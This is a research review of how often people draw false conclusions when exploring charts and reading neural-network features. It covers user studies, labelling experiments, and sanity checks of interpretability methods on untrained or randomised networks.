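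The 73.8% can't be applied to someone browsing features, because the rate there would depend on how many features have a meaning that a reader could find, and this differs between dictionaries, layers and models. It would also depend on how the person browses. A random-feature button may bring up many unreadable features, while a search for a specific word starts from a set with a much higher share of readable ones.

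### Answering set questions

Battle and Heer (2019) found far fewer errors among people exploring data with Tableau, a commercial tool. Sarma, Pu and colleagues present this study as the main contrast to the 2018 experiment in *Odds and Insights* (2024). Battle and Heer gave participants specific questions, such as which of four parts of an aircraft seemed to get damaged the most. At most 25% of the answers were wrong, and Battle and Heer concluded that the participants were "cautious analysts". They suggested that their participants were better with data than the students, and that focused tasks leave less room for error.

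The two numbers measure different things. The 25% is the share of wrong answers to questions someone else had chosen, while the 73.8% is the share of false claims among patterns that students picked out themselves. A question about aircraft damage also has an answer in the records, so anyone who reads the right chart correctly will get it right without having to judge whether the pattern would hold in a wider population. Chance patterns, which caused most of the students' errors, therefore cause few errors on such a question.

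Still, both groups explored their data interactively, so the use of an interactive tool can't explain the large gap between them. The tasks, the people and the data all differed. Examining a model to answer a narrow question, such as whether a feature responds more to French or to German text, is closer to Battle and Heer's task than browsing for anything interesting.

### Judging many charts for money

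Sarma and colleagues saw two problems with the 2018 experiment. Students faced no penalty for false claims, so some may have tried to list as many insights as possible. The tool's charts also didn't show how uncertain an average was, which students needed to know to judge whether a difference would hold in the population. The team designed a preregistered experiment with 180 online participants that addressed both problems.

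Participants played a manager deciding which sales regions made a profit. Each region had 200 shops, but its chart was based on only 20 of them. Each screen showed 12, 16 or 20 regions, and the participant marked each one as profitable or not. Everyone did 30 screens, ten of each size. Each region had a 70% chance of being unprofitable on average.

A third of the participants saw a dot for each shop. Another third saw the average profit with a bar showing its 50% confidence interval. The rest saw a density curve, which is tallest over the most plausible values of the average. Participants earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 if they were wrong. They earned 10 points for correctly marking a region as unprofitable and lost 40 if they were wrong. The team chose the ratio of 150 to 50 to encourage people to keep their false discovery rate at or below 25%.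 Participants who scored well enough received a cash bonus.

The team compared the participants with two mechanical strategies. The uncorrected strategy tests each region separately at the 25% level, without adjusting for the number of regions. The other applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the whole screen.

| | False positives, as a share of all charts | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
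| People who saw dots | about 25% | higher than the uncorrected strategy |
| People who saw averages with intervals | 14–15% | 39% |
| People who saw density curves | 10–13% | 34% |
| Uncorrected strategy | 19–22% | 43–46% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg strategy | 1–4% | 5–17% |

People who saw the raw dots did worse than a strategy that doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. Their descriptions of their methods help explain why. Of the 60 people in this group, 39 counted the dots above and below zero, which ignores how far each dot is from zero. Some of them gave outliers extra weight to compensate. In the density group, 28 of 60 looked at how much of the curve fell below zero, which is close to the right calculation. But the people who made fewer false claims also missed more of the profitable regions.

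A feature dashboard is more like the dots because it shows individual examples and leaves the reader to judge how reliable the pattern is. Sarma and colleagues' results suggest that people judge this badly even with only 20 examples and a single yes-or-no question.

Participants did not become more cautious when there were more charts. With intervals, the share of false positives was 14.8% on screens of 12 charts and 14.2% on screens of 20. With density curves, it rose from 10.4% to 13.2%. Thirty-seven participants said they had adjusted their strategy, but only two described anything like planning for the number of comparisons. More often, people became stricter after losing points. A few guessed at random after a bad score.

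Sarma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people correct for multiple comparisons only imperfectly. But under these rules, participants had little reason to be stricter with 20 charts than with 12. Let q be the chance that a region is profitable. Marking it as profitable gains 50q − 150(1 − q) points on average, and marking it as unprofitable gains 10(1 − q) − 40q. Marking it as profitable is therefore better when q is above 0.64, regardless of how many other charts are on the screen. With a fixed standard, more charts produce more false positives (about 1.8 per screen of 12 and 2.8 per screen of 20 for people who saw intervals), but the share of discoveries that are false can stay the same.

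The same calculation shows that the participants were too lenient in general. To earn the most points, they should have reported a region only if its chance of being unprofitable was at most 36%. In the interval group, 39% of all reported regions were unprofitable, so the average report exceeded that limit. As in the 2018 experiment, accepting weak evidence for each pattern explains more of the errors than failing to account for the number of patterns examined.

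Individual scores varied widely around these averages. About a third of the density group and a quarter of the interval group finished with a positive score, close to what the Benjamini-Hochberg strategy earned, but nobody in the dots group did. The uncorrected strategy outscored 35% of the density group, 48% of the interval group and 80% of the dots group.

Everyone in this experiment had the same payment scheme and saw a running score, so the team could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the displays. The running score is less realistic than the payment, because a researcher who mislabels a feature gets no immediate penalty and may never hear about the mistake. Sarma and colleagues suspect that people without immediate feedback would be less likely to allow for multiple comparisons.

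The participants also had no control over what they saw, because the team chose the charts and the question and put everything needed for a decision on one screen. False discovery rates were still 34% or higher, so a high rate doesn't require interactive exploration.

### The same kind of data in ready-made charts

In *Exploring the Effects of Aggregation Choices on Untrained Visualization Users' Generalizations*, Nguyen, Qiao and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment much like the 2018 one, but without the exploration. They generated shopping data in nearly the same way and also asked for reliable observations, but gave each participant 15 ready-made charts.

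Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters what a tool draws by default. Some tools reduce an attribute to a single bar for its average or total, and others plot every record. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, warn that tools built to make patterns easy to see can lead analysts to overlook variation, and they give averaging by default as an example. Nguyen and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 90 online participants each, most of whom had little training in statistics. Every participant saw some charts with only the average, some with every record and some with both. The charts drew on 1,000 records in one experiment and 50 in the other.

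The display made no reliable difference to accuracy. For all three kinds of chart, between 65% and 67% of the observations were true with 1,000 records, and between 49% and 53% with 50 records. But the display did affect how people expressed themselves. In the experiment with 50 records, people stated only whether an effect existed, without mentioning its size, in 55% of the observations from average-only charts and 38% of those from charts that showed every record. They were also about 4 to 6 points less confident, on a 100-point scale, when they saw every record without the average. So Hullman and Gelman's warning is consistent with how people described the patterns, but not with the number of errors they made.

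The amount of data mattered much more. Participants who had a twentieth of the records made only 8% fewer observations (1,608 instead of 1,743), and the share of true observations fell from 66% to 52%. The instructions gave the sample size, so these participants should have reported far fewer observations.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their observations were correct. Although the instructions asked for reliable observations, people rated their confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for only a quarter of their observations in the first experiment and a third in the second. In the first experiment, they were only 1 to 5 points less confident when they were wrong, and keeping only the more confident observations hardly improved accuracy. If the same is true of people who label features, a researcher can't make a list of labels much more accurate by deleting the ones that feel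 doubtful.

Participants made far more errors with charts that showed a number for each of several categories, such as purchases by region, than with other charts. Only 45% of the observations from these charts were true with 1,000 records and 40% with 50, compared with 80% and 66% for charts of two numerical attributes. Many participants had picked out two categories and claimed a difference that didn't exist in the population. Five categories make ten pairs, so someone can make ten comparisons just by looking at one fixed chart.

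### Why the explorers did worse

The average participant in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments was right 67% of the time with 1,000 records and 52% with 50. The average student in the 2018 experiment was right 37.5% of the time, with tables of 300 or 1,000 rows. Nguyen and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. One is that people who make a chart themselves usually have a question or a hope in mind, and confirmation bias may make them more likely to see an effect in it.

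Nguyen and colleagues' other explanations are at least as plausible. They suggest that the students felt pressure to report something because an experimenter was in the room throughout. They also made the real relationships in their own data stronger, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.8, while some in the 2018 data were close to zero. They suppose that the students dismissed very weak relationships as absent and were marked wrong for it. That can't have been a major cause, because the 2018 totals include only one wrongly denied relationship in 155 claims. Weak relationships could still have lowered the students' accuracy by leaving fewer visible patterns for them to report correctly.

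The charts differed too. A third of Nguyen and colleagues' charts showed a single attribute, and with 1,000 records, 83% of the observations about these charts were true. Observations about a single attribute, such as shoppers' average age, are fairly easy to get right with that many records. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, the gap of 15 to 30 points can't be attributed to exploration or any other single cause.

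Direct comparisons of interactive and fixed displays measure things other than false discoveries. *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (2021) tested 472 people, who used either a fixed or an interactive chart to work out a probability. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many got it right (p = 0.41). This is mild evidence that interactive features don't make people worse at reading a chart. But the task had one question and one correct answer, so nobody could explore the data and pick out a chance pattern.

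Wootton, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Charting EDA*, studied something much closer to browsing. They watched 13 people who regularly explore data for work, five of them data scientists, as each analysed one dataset with fixed charts and another with interactive ones, for about 25 minutes each. With interactive charts, participants began talking about relationships between attributes 15% earlier and made more complex observations about them. All of them used the fixed charts first, so practice may account for part of this. Earlier and more complex observations are an improvement only if enough of them are true. A complex claim, such as a difference found only among older customers with high incomes, is usually based on fewer records and involves more choices during the analysis. In the 2018 experiment, false claims drew on 46% of the records on average and true ones on 59%, though that difference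 was not statistically significant.

Testing for confirmation bias would require changing what people expect while keeping the chart the same. The chart also has to be open to more than one reading, or expectations will have little effect on how people read it. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (2026), which examines how beliefs about causes affect the reading of charts, assessed ambiguity by asking ten people whether a trend or a set of clusters stood out more in each of 30 scatterplots with the labels removed. It relied on people's judgments because no established formula measures how ambiguous a chart is. Researchers could do the same with sets of snippets that fit two different labels.

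An experimenter could isolate the effect of choosing what to look at by pairing each explorer with a partner who sees the same charts in the same order but doesn't choose them. If the explorers reported more false patterns than their partners, the likely cause would be choosing the charts, because both groups would have looked at the same data the same number of times.

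## Experiments with people reading neurons and features

Researchers knew the correct answers for the generated tables of shopping data, but they don't have them for the features of an ordinary trained network. Most experiments with interpretability displays have therefore tested something easier to check, such as whether people notice a planted fault or can predict when part of a network will respond.

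### Planted faults in income data

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who build models could find faults using two popular explanation tools, InterpretML and SHAP. These tools show how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a model's predictions, but they don't show what happens inside a neural network.

The team interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, then built six such problems into a task based on 1994 US census data. It trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists each got a notebook with the data, a model and one of the tools, explored them freely, and then answered ten questions.

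| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The team had set the age of some high earners to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 of 11 |

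The average participant noticed 2.5 of the six problems, though the team counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The questions more or less raised the two problems that most people noticed, for example by asking whether the model would work on current data. Participants had to spot the other four in the data or the displays, and did so in 11 of 44 cases. They still rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

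The false ages made the model predict unusually high incomes at exactly 38. One participant saw this in the chart, wrote "not sure why", and decided that it made sense. Another compared average ages with a separate statistical test, got the same answer as SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The tools had described the models correctly, but these participants mistook an oddity in the data for a fact about people. The second test repeated the oddity because it used the same data.

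The team then showed fixed displays to 197 people who worked with machine learning and surveyed them. For a random half, it swapped the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false names had less confidence in the model. But their confidence in the explanations was not measurably lower, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions and just as willing to use the model. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready to use. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately describe what its main axis measured.

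More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. So the over-trust varied, and some people used the tools as their designers intended.

This study dates from a time when explanation tools mostly dealt with tables of data, and it can't show how often people mislabel features. Missing a planted fault is also a different error from reporting a pattern that isn't there. The study is relevant to browsing because several people saw something strange and found a way to make sense of it. Researchers who studied the insides of vision networks later tested people's understanding by asking them to make predictions.

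### Predicting which image activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit was one channel, with its activation averaged over the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

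The researchers wanted to evaluate synthetic images, which a computer makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to maximize the unit's response. They included natural photographs only as a simple comparison. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones, and were close to chance with no reference images. In a second experiment with 23 people, natural images were again more helpful, and there was no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who didn't.

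Someone can pick the right photograph without knowing which part of it activates the unit. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, for example, so a person could pick the right dog photograph without knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tried to test whether people know which part matters. They took a photograph that activates a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a greyish square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more.

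| Reference images | Picking the stronger photograph | Predicting the effect of covering a part |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Natural photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The right-hand column comes from 50 online participants per condition, with different people in each. People could do better than chance without any reference images because a square over the main object usually matters more than one over the sky. Always choosing the copy with its main object uncovered was correct 63% of the time. Seeing the reference images raised people's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, and the two researchers who designed the task did at most 6 points better than the online participants.

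The high scores in the first task also depended on using photographs that produced extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time. The team then repeated the task for two of the networks with slightly less extreme test photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy still fell sharply. The team also tried synthetic reference images for one of these networks, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easier version were not reliably the easiest in the harder one.

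The drop is what one would expect if people form labels that fit little beyond the highest activations. Part of it may come from a smaller difference between the two photographs, which would make the task harder even for someone with the right label. The drop probably doesn't mean that the units switch to unrelated behaviour just below their maximum, because the harder photographs came from the same smooth distribution of activations.

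### What a correct prediction shows about a label

None of these participants had to write down a label. Suppose a unit responds to yellow and black stripes, and the photographs that activate it most strongly all show bees. The test photographs are a bee and a lorry. Someone who thinks the unit detects bees will choose correctly, and so will someone who thinks it detects insects, flowers or anything yellow. A correct choice is evidence against a label such as "vehicles", but it doesn't show which of the labels that favour the bee is right. Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were "often surprised" when participants identified the correct image, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

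People can even score above chance without learning anything about what activates a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the most strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. They could use the weakly activating images to judge what did not activate the unit and eliminate one of the two answers.

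For the network with the 60% baseline, people had earlier scored 83% with proper reference images. If people either recognise the pattern or fall back on elimination, they recognised it in (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or about 58%, of the trials, instead of the 66% implied by a baseline of 50%. So elimination explains part of the high scores but far from all of them, and people do learn something from the reference images about what activates a unit most strongly.

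Testing a steering label on one sentence about steering and one about cooking gives similarly limited evidence, because many other labels would pass too.

Colin and colleagues designed tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They used SAE features from six vision models and analysed responses from 377 people. After seeing examples for a feature, some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought it would be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical scores for the six models ranged from 71 to 86. People could therefore apply what they had learned from the examples to new images, though they did better with some models than others.

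Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An AI model then measured how similar each description was to the images that activate the feature most. Typical similarities were between 0.25 and 0.27, compared with 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and images. This test is lenient because it compares the description with these images rather than new ones, so a description that is much too narrow could score well.

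Participants' confidence was only weakly related to the quality of the descriptions, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They were most confident about features from the model DINOv2, which ranked last on both the clicks and the agreement between different people's descriptions. People reading charts in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments were also poor judges of when they were right, so the problem doesn't seem limited to one kind of display.

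The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) was a more complete test because it asked the same people to label features and then predict their activations. The features came from a model of bird photographs. The 21 initial participants looked at five strongly activating images, named the concept, and then estimated activations on other images. This took 25 minutes on average for only two features, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. The researchers excluded people whose labels for both features were missing or very unspecific. That exclusion makes sense for checking whether people who understood the task agree with an AI labeller, but a study of browsing would need to count vague labels among the failures.

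### Scoring labels on the whole range of activations

Earlier studies usually tested a neuron's label by showing people the images that activated it most strongly and asking how well the label matched them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that these ratings don't show whether the label fits weaker activations, or whether the neuron responds to everything the label describes.

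The team instead showed online workers a label and a set of images, and asked them to mark the images that contained the concept. The workers didn't see the neuron's activations. The team then calculated how strongly the marks correlated with the activations across all the images. If a neuron labelled "lizard" didn't activate for most lizards, the correlation would fall, even if the images that activated it most were all lizards.

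Most images don't contain a given concept, such as a lizard, so workers shown a random sample would mostly see images without it. The team used an AI image model to choose the images likely to affect the correlation most, and corrected the calculation for this uneven sampling. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30, so the team could evaluate 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels for $720. The labels came from five automatic methods, each applied to 100 random neurons in each of two vision networks.

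The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. On average, even the best method's labels described only a small part of what the neurons did. Some of the low correlation is due to the workers, who were wrong about 13% of the time even for clear concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard. With that error rate, one worker would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 images without lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining two workers' answers with a prior estimate from the AI image model.

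Worker error can't fully explain the low scores, because scores were also low when the AI image model replaced the workers. The best single-concept method then reached 0.24 for one network and 0.30 for the other. A better explanation is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no single short label can cover. Labels might do better for SAE features, which are meant to respond to one thing each.

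The best method was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two of the weaker methods used language models to write detailed labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think these labels were too specific because they relied on the images that activated each neuron most strongly. Someone who reads only the top-activating examples on a dashboard relies on the same kind of evidence, though the experiment tested automatic labels, not human ones.

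AI models may be able to replace human raters in larger tests of this kind. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 SAE features would be active, making 450 predictions each. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3% of the time. But two readers can agree on a false label if both have seen the same one-sided examples.

### Watching people explore SAE features

In all of these experiments, participants looked at units chosen for them. Studies of exploration tools let people choose for themselves, but have mostly tested whether the tool is useful. For example, *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a study in which 12 computer science students used a tool for finding features related to a concept. The study was meant to evaluate the tool's parts and overall design.

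One of its examples shows how interaction can correct a label. A user looking for superhero features found one that seemed close, but testing showed that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. With only a fixed page of superhero examples, the user might have kept the original label. This is one case chosen to illustrate a tool, so it doesn't show how often people run such tests or accept the results.

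In the pilot by Kerrigan and colleagues with five PhD students, participants often asked to see the whole article instead of a few words around the strongest token. Some read snippets for features associated with the model's mistakes and thought the mistakes were reasonable. Without the full article, they couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's topic label was wrong.

Several participants also doubted the quality of the SAE, partly because some features made no sense to them or didn't respond to test sentences as expected. One said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". These doubts could be healthy caution or another way to excuse a failed test. The study reported no cases of people reading too much into a feature, but nobody scored the participants' interpretations.

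### Seeing someone else's label first

When Neuronpedia was still a game, players worried that seeing other people's answers would bias their own. One said they avoided looking at the suggestions until they had formed an opinion. The developer agreed there was some risk, but had made the answers visible partly to stop players from submitting near-duplicates.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people see a feature's label before its examples. The Neuronpedia game is slight evidence that people can resist a suggested label, since half of the labels players submitted scored higher than GPT-4's. But a player who accepted a bad suggestion had no reason to submit another label, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often that happened.

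The survey by Kaur and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. Some participants saw the inputs with their names swapped, and they were no more likely to express suspicion than participants who saw the correct names. However, they had little to check the names against except their own sense of what affects income. A dashboard for a neuron or feature also shows examples that activate it, which may contradict a bad label.

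Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *DECODE* by asking experts to find the pattern in a feature's examples themselves before judging the labels that several AI models wrote for it. This seems sensible and adds little work, but they demonstrated it in a case study with three experts and did not compare it with showing the labels first.

An experiment could use features whose labels have already passed careful tests. Before reading a feature's examples, some participants would see the correct label, some would see a plausible label borrowed from a similar feature, and some would see no label. If people accepted the borrowed label much more often when they saw it first than when they judged it after reading the examples, that would show that the order affects their judgment. The harm would depend on how often real suggested labels are wrong.

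### The missing direct experiment

There also appears to be no published study that randomly assigns people to interactive or static views of a model's internals and counts their false claims. Such a study would directly test whether interaction causes more false discoveries. The evidence from charts and the experiments described here can't replace it.

Kaur and colleagues had one group explore a notebook and another look at fixed displays of the same data, but they didn't assign people to the groups randomly, and the groups answered different questions. Zimmermann and colleagues did assign people randomly in 2021, but only between kinds of fixed image. The user study in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) did the same, comparing three sets of synthetic images and a control condition without images. Participants in these image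 experiments couldn't choose the next unit, change an input or decide that a unit had no clear meaning.

To fill this gap, a researcher could randomly assign people to fixed or interactive dashboards for the same SAE and ask them for claims about its features. Judges would test each claim on new text without knowing which group it came from, using a threshold chosen in advance for how well a claim must predict a feature's activation. Some features should have no interpretable meaning, so that "nothing clear" is sometimes the right answer.

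The experiment needn't be very large. Suppose 30% of claims from fixed pages are false and interaction raises this to 40%. A study would need about 350 claims per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 70 people per group making five claims each, or somewhat more people because one person's mistakes tend to be related. Kaur and colleagues recruited 197 people for their survey, so a study of this size is feasible, although people who can read SAE features may be harder to find.

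The result would depend on what the researcher held constant. If both groups had to examine the same ten features, the experiment would test whether interaction makes people better or worse at reading each one. Typing in text might well reduce errors, as it did for the user with the superhero feature. If both groups instead had an hour and could report whatever they found, the interactive group might look at many more features and pick out more chance patterns. Interaction could therefore improve people's judgment of a single feature and still lead them to publish more false claims.

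## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them. If a researcher skips the training, or scrambles the weights afterwards, the network has no learned mechanism for recognising steering, sentiment or anything else, so an analysis should find none. The researcher runs the whole analysis on this random network, from collecting activations to naming what they represent, and checks whether it still produces an explanation. If it does, a similar explanation of a trained network is poor evidence that training produced the pattern.

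*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) recounts a famous precedent from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time picked out voxels that seemed to predict the emotional situations. Some voxels passed by chance because the analysis tested many of them without correcting for multiple comparisons.

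Unlike the dead salmon, which couldn't see the photographs, a random network processes its input. Its activations depend on the text it receives, so they can contain real patterns that have nothing to do with learning.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for that, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that these correlations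 would not remain significant after correction.

The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, to predict the sentiment of sentences. It did better than chance on sentences outside its training set. This result is harder to dismiss, because if the probe was right 60% of the time, the p-value for 300 sentences would be about 0.0003, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.004 for testing twelve layers.

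The probe probably worked because people use different words in good and bad reviews. Even with random weights, the average over a sentence keeps some trace of its words. The probe was trained on the correct labels, so it could learn which traces go with praise. The average did contain information about sentiment, but that information came from the reviews, and it was the probe that learned to use it.

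### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

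| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Before training | Random, as at the start of training | Random, as at the start of training |
| Control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears |

The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. An AI model labelled each feature from its strongest examples, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in other snippets activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, which may explain why an earlier study of a one-layer model, by Bricken and colleagues, found that such scores separated the two.

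The control, which had trained weights but meaningless inputs, scored poorly, while a random network with consistent inputs scored well. So the scores seem to depend mainly on each word having the same embedding every time it appears, which doesn't require training.

Heap and colleagues list a feature from a fully randomised network that is active on "Stark" in a passage about Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in "Tony Stark". The AI labeller wrongly described it as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A person would probably label it "the word Stark", but would still have found a clean, readable feature in a network that had learned nothing. Features from the trained model can look much the same. The strongest examples for one of them all contain the word "Development", and its label is about economic concepts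 and growth.

The trained and random networks differed in a way that the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels. Random networks had few or no such features. The team therefore argues that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models, but doesn't claim that they find nothing real.

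### Where the patterns come from

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose an input vector x is a mixture of a few active concepts, so that x = Dz + noise. Here z lists the strength of every concept, mostly zeros, and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same. An SAE that could recover the concepts from x may therefore also recover them from Wx.

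Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and this argument doesn't strictly apply to those. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one such step, and found that SAEs could describe the output with few active features even when the input was pure noise. Random networks may therefore add some structure of their own. The team did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

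Méloux and colleagues give an example of inherited structure. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations on their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes on the output of random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. A researcher who looked only at the last trained layer would correctly conclude that it contains the locations, but would wrongly credit the layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

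The "random" network in this experiment used the trained model's embeddings, so only its later layers had learned nothing. The same is true of one of Heap and colleagues' versions. Random baselines rule out different things depending on which parts of the network are random.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that labels for features of a random GPT-2 can score highly, but they also found a measure that distinguishes it from a trained GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the trained GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and checked whether each feature had a close match in the other SAEs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. With the random GPT-2, that share was far smaller.

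A dashboard normally shows features from one SAE, so its readers can't see whether a feature would reappear in another run. But a feature that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily a false discovery. The trained GPT-2's unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing up the same structure in different ways.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their best-known comparison, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Labels for these features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing.

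However, the limit still let the directions move a long way. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with any target at a right angle to its start. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these features could learn a great deal. When the team instead set the weights that determine when each feature is active at random and froze them, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Even this result doesn't give a rate for networks that have learned nothing, because the SAE was applied to a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

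Some measures pass this kind of test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores for how well features match annotated concepts in images fell sharply when the researchers used an untrained SAE or random activations. But the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, CKNNA.

### The earlier dispute over saliency maps

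Researchers had a similar argument about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a model should change when the model's weights change. For example, the explanation of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair of weights, so new weights must give a new explanation. The team randomised the weights in all layers at once, in successive layers cumulatively, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights. A map that only traces edges can look convincing because the object that the classifier should be using also has edges.

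Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the network's gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the images. It used images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The method had failed the original test at least partly because it could not have passed with the images used.

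The same could be true of SAEs. Ordinary web text has many features that are just a single word, and these look alike in trained and random networks. A test limited to features that cover many different words might distinguish trained networks from random ones much better.

### Interventions on random networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions, in which the researcher changes the network and watches what happens, can fail in the same way as reading examples if the search for what to change is flexible enough.

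The main language task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name. If a model works this way, replacing that record with one from a sentence that has the opposite order should change the answer.

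To find the record, the researchers trained an alignment map. It converts activations into new coordinates, lets the researchers swap some of those coordinates between two sentences, and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps change the answers as the algorithm predicts. With a flexible, non-linear map, the results matched the algorithm's predictions almost perfectly even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map had probably learned to do the task itself.

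Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. This is a reason to prefer them, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify allowing only linear maps, and linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself. They also proved that under certain assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network. One assumption is that the network solves the task, so only the experiments support the finding about random networks.

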